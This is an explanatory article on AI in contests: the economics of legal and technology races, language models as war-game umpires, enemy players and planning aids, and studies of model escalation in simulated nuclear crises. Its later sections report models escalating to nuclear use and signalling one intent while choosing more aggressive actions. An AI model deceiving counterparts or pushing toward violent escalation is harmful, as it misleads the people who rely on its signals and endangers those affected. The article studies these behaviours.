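# AI as a competitive tool in war games, litigation and technology races

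## What it means to use AI as a competitive tool

A competitive tool improves a party's position relative to a rival, whether or not it makes anyone better off overall. Armed forces, litigants, companies and states now use artificial intelligence (AI) this way when they prepare for war, fight lawsuits and try to develop technology ahead of one another. Economists call these situations contests. In a contest, a party's reward depends on doing better than a rival, so one side's effort, such as spending on lawyers or soldiers, raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other's. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* lists elections, lawsuits, wars, sports leagues and patent races as examples.

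The economist Gordon Tullock started the study of contests in 1967, when he argued that his colleagues had underestimated the cost of monopolies. Companies fight to obtain a monopoly through patent suits, bribes and lobbying, and the fight uses up most of the profit. In trade, by contrast, both parties agree to the exchange and expect to gain. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* separates contests that produce nothing of value to society from those that yield something useful along the way. He writes that a planner who cared about general welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights and might subsidise contests in research and development.

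### An edge over a rival and a gain for everyone

The same technology can make people more productive and give them power over others. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their national product per head, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an essay on military competition. British and German workers could produce more without taking anything from Russians. But industry also made armies stronger, and Europeans gained at other people's expense, occupying or controlling over 80 per cent of the world's land surface by 1914.

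AI can make lawyers more productive without benefiting their clients. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish inputs (lawyers' hours, talent, software) from outputs (motions, briefs, contracts), and outputs from outcomes, such as a favourable settlement. AI can raise lawyers' output per hour, but the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side's work is better, so if both sides produce more, neither may be closer to winning. Estate planning usually has no opponent, so a cheaper document can save the client money.

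AI can give a contestant better information than its rival has, the chance to move first, more materiel, and a larger set of moves to choose from, according to *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (2026), a paper on disruptive technology. The rival can respond to any of these advantages. Even the most capable AI systems have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, and moves and countermoves may settle into a new balance.

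### What winning means in war games, lawsuits and technology races

A war game is a simulated conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next. Armed forces use war games to explore choices, train officers and test plans. Deciding the outcome of each move is called adjudication, and can rely on expert judgement, agreement among the players, a computer model or fixed rules. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the term "war game" for games in which people make the decisions; if an automated system makes them, the exercise counts as computer-assisted analysis. Many researchers also use the term for games between AI models.

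The people who pay for a war game want to do better in a real war, and losing the game can help them more than winning it. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain could intervene. Britain then reworked its plans, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) partly credits the game with putting the British army in the right place in 1914. The ministry published the handbook to revive war gaming and picked cases that supported that aim, but it also concedes that war games cannot guarantee success. NATO's handbook adds that they are not predictive. An AI system that beats every human player may therefore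 have mastered only the rules of a simulation.

In a lawsuit, winning can mean a judgment, a dismissal or a settlement on good terms. A party can pursue these by making better arguments or by making the case expensive for the other side, since the party with the higher costs will tend to accept a worse settlement. Curl and colleagues find this second tactic in discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Lawyers demand far more than they need, or bury the useful pages under useless ones. *Gordon Tullock's Critique of Common Law* recounts that Tullock regarded courtroom combat as wasteful in the same way as the fight for a monopoly.

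A technology race is a competition to develop or deploy a technology before a rival, where being earlier is worth more. In a patent race, the law defines both what counts as winning and what the winner gets. There is no such definition for races between frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Winning there might mean having the most capable model, the most customers or, for a state, military superiority, and a party can lead on one of these while trailing on another.

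### Races, arms races and the security dilemma

Competition is a race to the extent that the reward goes to whoever arrives first. Ordinary market competition does not have to be a race. A company that enters late can still sell a better or cheaper product, several companies can profit at once, and buyers benefit from the rivalry.

An arms race is a narrower kind of competition, in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more states at once, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 or 25. US spending on military AI did not meet this test in 2020,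 when one estimate put it at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is out of date, but the distinction between an arms race and a wider technology race still holds. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and two states could race to adopt it across their economies without an arms race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", and people in Congress and in companies often cite a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly, according to an article in Lawfare. Lawyers and biologists also use "arms race" as a metaphor for any cycle of adaptation and response.

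States can fall into competition even when none of them wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how the steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) treats this mechanism as key to explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

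Glaser also pointed out a gap in the definition. Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, and may even deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, after which both states may have paid for new weapons only to end with the same balance of power, or may face a worse kind of war. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

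### A worked example

A model that Tullock published in 1980 makes this reasoning exact. Two equal rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth V. A spends x, B spends y, and A wins with probability x/(x+y). A's expected net reward is therefore

V · x/(x+y) − x.

A should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V·y/(x+y)² = 1. The same condition for B is V·x/(x+y)² = 1. Both can hold only if x = y, and substituting gives x = V/4. Each side wins half the time, so it expects to win V/2 and net V/4 after its spending. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. If the prize is a patent worth $36 million, each company spends $9 million and expects to net $9 million, so together they spend half the patent's value. The share rises with more contestants, and ten equal rivals would together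 spend 90 per cent of the prize.

Suppose A acquires an AI tool that doubles the effect of every dollar it spends. Its chance of winning becomes 2x/(2x+y), and the two conditions become 2V·y/(2x+y)² = 1 and 2V·x/(2x+y)² = 1. Again x = y, but now each side spends 2V/9. A wins with probability 2/3 and nets 2V/3 − 2V/9 = 4V/9. B wins with probability 1/3 and nets V/9. In the patent case, A nets $16 million and B $4 million. Each spends $8 million instead of $9 million, because an uneven contest gives both sides less reason to add another dollar. Corchón shows that two contestants with the same costs and the same valuation of the prize spend equal amounts under a broad class of rules, even if the rules favour one of them.

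If B buys the tool too, the doubling cancels out, because 2x/(2x+2y) is just x/(x+y). Each side's chance of winning returns to 1/2, and each spends V/4 on the fight, the same as before either had the tool. Each therefore nets V/4 less the price of the tool. Because each dollar now buys twice as much legal work, the two sides do twice as much of it for the same result.

Whether they buy depends on the price, c. If B has no tool, buying one raises A's reward from V/4 to 4V/9, a gain of 7V/36 before the price. If B has the tool, buying raises A's reward from V/9 to V/4, a gain of 5V/36. At any price below 5V/36, then, A should buy whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both buy, and both end up with V/4 − c, which is worse than the V/4 they would have had if neither had bought. For the $36 million patent the threshold is $5 million. At a price of $3 million, the net rewards in millions of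 dollars are:

| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 13 |
| **A buys** | A 13, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If the tool costs between $5 million and $7 million, only one company buys it, because it is worth the price only to a company whose rival lacks it. Neither buys it above $7 million. The $6 million that the two companies lose in the bottom right corner goes to the tool's seller, so it is a loss to them but not necessarily to society.

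Game theorists call the pattern in the table a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis contrasts it with the Stag Hunt, in which each hunter does best by helping to catch the stag as long as the others help too. Hunters who trust each other will therefore cooperate. Trust isn't enough in the table, because even if A were certain that B would abstain, A would get $9 million by abstaining too and $13 million by not abstaining. Restraint can become rational if the same rivals expect to meet repeatedly.

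Officials reasoned in this way long before AI. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage; if Russia alone did, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum favoured building but, as Jervis points out, left out the possibility that neither side would build.

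### Where real contests differ

Tullock's formula covers only the contestants. A lawsuit also produces a verdict, and more work on both sides may help the court reach the right one. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) therefore make success depend on the defendant's true fault as well as on each side's effort. The weight of effort relative to the truth then affects how just and how costly the outcome is. Curl and colleagues doubt that improvements in legal work justify the added volume, since judges have limited time. The case for outside benefits is stronger in a technology race, because customers can use the products even if no company gains an advantage.

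Legal costs can also take up a larger share of the amount at stake than the half in the example. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000, so the two sides together spent more than the case was worth. One possible reason is that companies have goals beyond the case itself, such as discouraging future plaintiffs.

Rivals also do not always use the same tool equally well. With $36 million at stake, if A's tool doubles its effort while B's multiplies it by only 1.5, A wins with probability 4/7 and nets an average of about $11.8 million, against $6.6 million for B, before the price of the tool. A keeps this advantage for as long as it uses the tool better. Fish & Richardson's *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation* predicts a "durable advantage" for lawyers who master AI, although the firm sells legal services and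 has an interest in saying so. AI may also replace effort instead of multiplying it. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in applications for research funding, which observers have linked to AI, and suggests that the cost of effort might fall close to zero. It concludes that such contests need a different model.

The most serious thing the example leaves out is harm to everyone, since the worst that can happen in it is that a contestant loses its money and the prize. Real competitors may skip safety tests to save time. During development of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect because of schedule pressure, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, but fear of a rival can create the same kind of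 hurry. Some models of technology races include a risk of disaster that all the racers share.

Two questions remain, and neither can be answered by arithmetic. The first is whether AI gives one side an edge in war games, lawsuits and technology races, and whether that edge lasts once the rival has AI too. The second is whether these contests change how companies and governments build and release AI.

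## How armed forces use AI in war games

*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes how the US Army War College uses AI in war games "to get results and experience", not to see who would win. The phrase comes from a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched a war game at the college in 1914 and used it to explain why the officers played.

### Rigid and free games

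In the early 19th century a Prussian lieutenant, von Reisswitz, presented his general staff with Kriegsspiel, a rigid war game in which charts and tables determined the result of each move. Many officers disliked having to do so much calculation, and later designers developed Free Kriegsspiel, in which an umpire decides the result from experience. Some players then complained that nobody present knew how to run the free version properly.

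Armed forces still choose between rigid and free games. In a rigid game, anyone can check a ruling against the rules, but players spend time learning those rules, and the rules may oversimplify war. In a free game, an umpire can rule on a bluff or a diplomatic offer that no table covers, so the form suits political and strategic questions. However, two umpires may rule differently on the same move. Good umpires are also hard to find. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) describes war-gaming expertise as scarce.

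Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a plan in ordinary prose and write a plausible account of what happens next, which makes them most useful in free games. According to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a war-gaming practitioner, they now draft scenarios, write the events that organisers feed to players, play the enemy, record discussions, help with adjudication and draft the final report. A year or so earlier, most of these uses existed only in demonstrations. Practitioners disagree about how far they have spread. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, knows of very few professional games that have used AI as an independent player outside experiments.

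### Helping the umpire

The War College's game, Pacific Strategy, begins with Taiwan declaring independence and leads to a Chinese invasion. Student teams play the United States and China over three days. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second two months of war preparation and fighting, and the third 72 hours of combat. At the end of each turn, the teams brief their instructors for 30 minutes and hand in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long.

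In the trial, the instructors uploaded both plans to a language model that already had the scenario and the course readings. They asked it to find where the plans clashed and to recommend an outcome. They set no criteria, and the model assessed how each team balanced risk against decisiveness, combined its forces and worked with allies. When a turn led to a large battle, the instructors chose the winner and the model estimated the losses from a list of units. In a failed landing in southern Taiwan, for example, it estimated that two amphibious brigades lost about 70 per cent of their strength. The instructors also removed details the model had invented, and sometimes changed an outcome so that students had to deal with a particular problem.

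Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive", though they report no comparison with seminars adjudicated by hand. They also say the government's own AI service kept freezing and losing information, so instructors moved to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on personal subscriptions. They describe this as a security problem because the plans could reveal patterns in how American officers think, even though the scenarios were fictional and unclassified.

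*Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Musgrove in Small Wars Journal, describes how officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College used an AI agent to test two plans. They loaded army doctrine, orders and lists of each side's capabilities into the agent and told it to be an impartial umpire. When they described every friendly action in detail, its rulings consistently favoured the friendly side. They ran two agents in parallel for the second plan, and the one given only the main effort and key tasks produced results they considered far more realistic.

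In one ruling, on an attack by three friendly companies against more than five enemy companies, the agent left the friendly side with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent. This surprised the staff, who thought it too optimistic. The agent's explanation cited full support from aircraft and artillery, whereas the staff had unconsciously assumed that the support would achieve little. Friendly strength fell to 65 per cent when they reduced the effect of the artillery, to 70 per cent when they reduced only the air support, and to 55 per cent when they reduced both.

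Weist and colleagues take the reruns as proof that the agent's logic is sound. The reruns do show that its rulings responded sensibly to the inputs, and the exercise exposed an assumption the staff had not examined. But the agent took its effects from the army's own tables, so agreement with those tables cannot show that a real attack would go the same way. The staff had also just misjudged how realistic this attack was, so their sense of realism is an uncertain basis for choosing between prompts.

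NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested AI in several roles on 28 November 2025, in an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game without people and produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. Someone who reads only the transcript of such a game could miss illegal moves because the story is convincing. In the second, people played with help from AI, which taught the rules well but made mistakes in applying them. In the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better. The centre published no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

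### Turning plain orders into simulations

A language model can also be paired with other software that does the calculations. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland has built its Generative Wargaming (GenWar) Lab around this approach. Players speak as they would in a free game, but the software adds some of the discipline of a rigid one. One of the lab's tools, GenWar TTX, creates the digital setting and AI agents that act as staff advisers or enemy leaders. Another, GenWar Sim, connects the players to AFSIM, a government-owned combat simulation.

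A player types or says an order such as "attack here, defend there". The language model turns the order into database entries, and other code converts those entries into commands for AFSIM. The simulation uses physics models to compute what happens, and the language model describes the result in plain language. The lab's staff told Defense News, in an article that Army Times published, that players can go back a turn and try something else because the system logs every step. The language model can still misinterpret an order, in which case AFSIM will correctly calculate the consequences of the wrong order.

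According to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the developers say results arrive in about a minute, compared with months for older methods. The comparison is loose, because studies lasting three to twelve months go into much more detail, and the lab does not intend to replace them. Kevin Mather, who leads GenWar, told Defense News that "we won't remotely claim" the AI players make optimal decisions. He wants them realistic enough to let people explore several strategies in one exercise. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports the use of AI in war games but worries that strategic analysis could be reduced to repeating what a language model wrote.

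### Playing the enemy

In October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced a tournament called Mindgame, in which service members, government civilians and defence contractors play against an AI opponent. The games use a commercial simulation, Command Professional Edition, and involve drone swarms and aircraft carrier groups. Strategy Robot developed the opponent, which plans using methods from game theory instead of following a script. A separate language model helps players review their mistakes afterwards. There are no results yet, because the tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*).

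An AI may win a naval war game with moves that would fail at sea. If the game's software overstates a missile's range, for example, any strong player would learn to rely on that missile, and a navy that copied the tactic would be worse off. Analysts can check for this by repeating a winning move in a different simulation or by identifying the assumptions it depends on. A tactic that passes these checks is worth having, and players who lose to it can learn about their own habits.

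Win rates in war games can mislead, as Chinese research shows. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a player built on a language model in 13 scenarios on MiaoSuan, a Chinese war-gaming platform. Its average win rate ranged from 5 per cent in the worst scenario to 65 per cent in the best two. In one scenario it averaged 50 per cent by losing every game against the platform's red opponent and winning every game against the blue one, which suggests an unbalanced scenario more than an average player. The experiment studied AI reasoning and does not show which systems the Chinese military uses to train officers or test plans.

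The US Air Force wants to use AI on both sides of its war games. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which an AI agent represents "every entity" in a game and can play against people, alongside them or against other agents. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force department's director of studies and analysis, said that the tools it uses to explore American plans "apply equally well" to the enemy's. He suggested that AI imitations of individual commanders might help to represent the confusion of war, which current games handle badly (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). China is a difficult case because it has not recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could study. Niewood described plans and gave no results.

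### Faster plans and better decisions

The best figures on AI as a planning aid come from another Air Force programme, a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from companies, watch military crews handle a simulated battle and then build tools to help them. The Air Force compares crews with and without the tools, and its research laboratory helps collect the data. The results therefore come from the Air Force, which is promoting the programme, rather than from the companies selling the software.

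The Air Force reported that in the first sprint, in 2025, the tools made decisions seven times faster. Crews handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense, a news site. The second sprint, that July, was about choosing a weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times more options than people produced alone, and accuracy "on par with human performance".

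Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. He told reporters that people had written three plans in about 16 minutes while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later tools to make fewer mistakes.

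His numbers give one plan every 0.8 seconds for the software and one every 320 seconds for people, a 400-fold difference. But someone still has to check each plan. If that takes two minutes whoever wrote it, a machine's plan takes about 121 seconds in total and a human plan 440, so the advantage falls to less than fourfold. This is still a large gain. Even if every human plan worked, the software would produce workable plans at a higher rate as long as more than about 27 per cent of its own did. But this calculation assumes that the check catches every error, and a hurried officer is most likely to miss subtle ones.

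The third sprint, in September 2025, required longer sequences of actions, such as moving aircraft between bases or coordinating a long-range strike. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official results. The tools were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the plans from the best of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

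These are the strongest official figures for the claim that AI improves plans as well as speeding them up. But they compare the best tool with typical people, and a fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew or the typical tool with typical people. Henley's account leaves out who judged the plans and how many each side produced. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. The error that General Claude had described was due to weather, so the 97 per cent figure does not show whether the tools had overcome that weakness. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

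A commander also has to choose between workable plans. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, more than anyone could compare in that time. The benefit then depends on how well the software ranks its options, or whether a few of them show the crew something it had missed. A better test would have crews fight the same battle with and without the tools, against a thinking opponent, and score the outcome.

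Later experiments have moved towards harder problems, but fewer figures are available for them. The Air Force held a larger event in May 2026, and its director, Colonel John Ohlund, reported a "significant acceleration" in decisions while the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Henley's official account from September 2026, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund describing a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but gives no figures for speed or viability. Such problems are closer to real command, but it is harder to define what counts as a "viable" answer to them.

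All the published comparisons are between crews with the tools and crews without them. If the opponent had equally good software, part of the advantage would cancel out, as it did for the two companies in the patent example. Some would remain, because a crew under missile attack has to beat the missile's flight time as well as the opposing staff.

### Can AI players stand in for people?

AI is harder to justify as a player in a game about human choices than as a planning tool, which can be useful even if it reasons nothing like a person. Cohen makes the case against AI players in matrix games, a free form in which players argue for what should happen next. Designers of these games care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins. People's grudges, preferences and fear of losing shape their choices, and they forget things. A language model can draw on more information than the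 best-informed official, which makes it a worse stand-in for one. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, likewise designs games to study how people decide with incomplete information (notes to Schneider and McSpadden, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, 2026).

Cohen doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game as an expert does. That goes further than her evidence, since developers could limit what a model knows or give it a commander's temperament. But they would then have to show that the model matched the person it was imitating. AI players' tendency to escalate makes this harder because its cause is still unclear, as League and Dawson (2026) stress in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

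Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that when AI both plays and adjudicates a war game, the same kind of generated text determines what an actor attempts and what happens as a result, so a mistaken idea about war can pass unchecked from the move into the ruling. Matlin argues that such games should not inform planning or policy without a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. He proposes using open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

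Supporters reply that human games are too expensive to repeat. A sponsor normally gets one or two runs with one group of players, whereas in Turn Zero, AI can run a scenario thousands of times, with different starting conditions and enemy behaviour, before any people play. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) adds that researchers rarely see the reasoning that leads to a human player's decision, which is partly why it uses models as experimental subjects.

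Running a model more times reduces chance error but not the model's bias, so whether more runs help depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose that human commanders would attack in 20 per cent of crises of a given type, and a model attacks in 40 per cent. A thousand runs of the model would give an estimate of about 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Ten thousand runs would narrow the margin to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 40 per cent. Ten games with human commanders would have a margin of about 25 points, but the estimate would centre on the correct figure of 20 per cent.

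The reply is much stronger when the aim is to find possibilities. If one run in 5,000 shows that an enemy could cut off a port the plan depends on, planners can check the port and the roads around it themselves, whether or not the AI thinks like a Chinese admiral. Even here, thousands of runs may stay within a narrow set of ideas, and Matlin lists a failure of strategic imagination among the main risks. People who play afterwards can look for what the AI runs missed. Among the jobs people do before the game, Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) puts particular weight on finding out what the sponsor really wants to learn, which is often not the question raised at the first meeting.

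*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) proposes measuring where AI players match people and where they differ, which could make the players more useful. GenWar's developers are working on this. Mather told AFCEA that it is easier to determine whether a model can imitate Americans playing the enemy than whether it can imitate the enemy itself. Analysts can test the first by giving people and models the same game, but enemy commanders are not available for comparison.

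## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers can put an AI model in charge of an imaginary country and record what it does in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues did this with five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated to some degree and tended to drift into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*.

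### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while Beta had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

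In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, publicly signals what it intends to do and privately picks an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 possible actions form a ladder from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gives each step a number that the models do not see. Nuclear signalling (announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration) is 125, a limited nuclear strike is 450, and full nuclear war is 1,000.

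The side that takes the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side wins outright if it leads by 5 points. Otherwise, the side with more territory when the turns run out wins.

Payne also added random accidents. Any action at 125 or above on the ladder has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong, depending on how high the model rates the risk of miscalculation. An accident moves the action up one to three steps, and only the side that suffers it knows it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games.

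| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Chose full nuclear war | never | never | once |
| Reached full nuclear war by accident | never | twice | never |

*(The wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves.)*

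Both sides signalled nuclear use, or went further, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, also in 95 per cent of games. The second figure may slightly overstate actual use because it counts every action at level 450 or above, including threats against cities at 850 and 950. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

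Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the response. The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, which made it look reliable, but at middle levels its actions were more aggressive than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

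Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so a player that concedes while its rival presses on automatically loses territory. Real governments can sometimes trade concessions and both end up better off than if they had fought. Payne's scoring does not allow for that outcome, and it does not count civilian deaths.

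### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 per cent in games without a deadline to 75 per cent in games with one, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. It lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with a deadline.

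GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. The sample is small, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If deadlines made no difference and the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, all of them would have landed in those eight only about 3 per cent of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline itself made the difference, because the deadline games also used different stories. In one, players are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, they are warned of the regime's destruction and told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The clearest evidence comes from a contest over mineral deposits, where the text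 doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there and still reached between 450 and 725. That supports Payne's reading, but there were only two games, and the winner-takes-all stakes are prominent in the text. Running the same story with and without a time limit would show whether the deadline itself matters.

GPT-5.2's two full nuclear wars resulted from the accident rule. The model chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) that it described as "strictly limited to military targets" in the other, and the rule then raised both actions to full nuclear war (1,000). Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, by the fourth turn of the scenario about a feared first strike.

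GPT-5.2's own choices still brought it close to full nuclear war. An accident can raise the escalation level by at most three steps, so it can cause full nuclear war only if the model has already chosen a level of 725 or higher.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers teach it which kinds to prefer. In his view, this training gives the model a high threshold for violence, which it can cross when facing certain defeat. He cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training data. Rivera's experiment offers some support, since the most escalatory of its five models was the only one without such training.

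### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's games are too few to measure small differences between models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collects far more data by having models respond to separate prompts instead of playing a game. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team, which included researchers at Scale AI, then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

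In the escalation scenarios, a model picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

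A model's behaviour in a crisis poorly predicted its answers to other nuclear questions. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of answers. Asked whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Five matching answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt would give it five times running on only about 44 per cent of them. More worryingly, a model's five answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 24 per cent of prompts. An official who asked such a model once could receive advice to threaten nuclear war when a second try would have recommended a non-nuclear option.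 All five runs agreed on 72 per cent of prompts for Gemini but only 25 per cent for DeepSeek.

### One question or a whole game

The benchmark found nuclear options in at most 23 per cent of answers and Payne found nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games, but the first figure is a rate per decision and the second is a rate per game. Payne's average game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, slightly above the highest rate in the benchmark, at least one strike would occur in about 47 per cent of games. Different models, harsher scenarios or the way one side's move provokes the other could explain the remaining gap.

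That last effect can appear only in repeated play. Payne's models could build a reputation and exploit it, misread an accident as an attack, or respond to a threat with a bigger one. In the benchmark, a model's choices don't affect what it faces next, and it cannot attach conditions to negotiations, consult allies or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" as an answer to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 cases, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

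The benchmark isolates causes better than a long game does, because researchers can change one word, such as the name of the country, keep everything else the same and measure the difference across thousands of answers. In a long game, a small change in the second turn can alter every later turn, so researchers would need many games to separate its effect from chance.

Neither study gave people the same choices as the models. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his games high by historical standards, but great powers have never fought a nuclear war and have come close in only a few crises. Human players might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewards it. A group of officers playing under Payne's rules would be a much better comparison.

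### Why do the models escalate?

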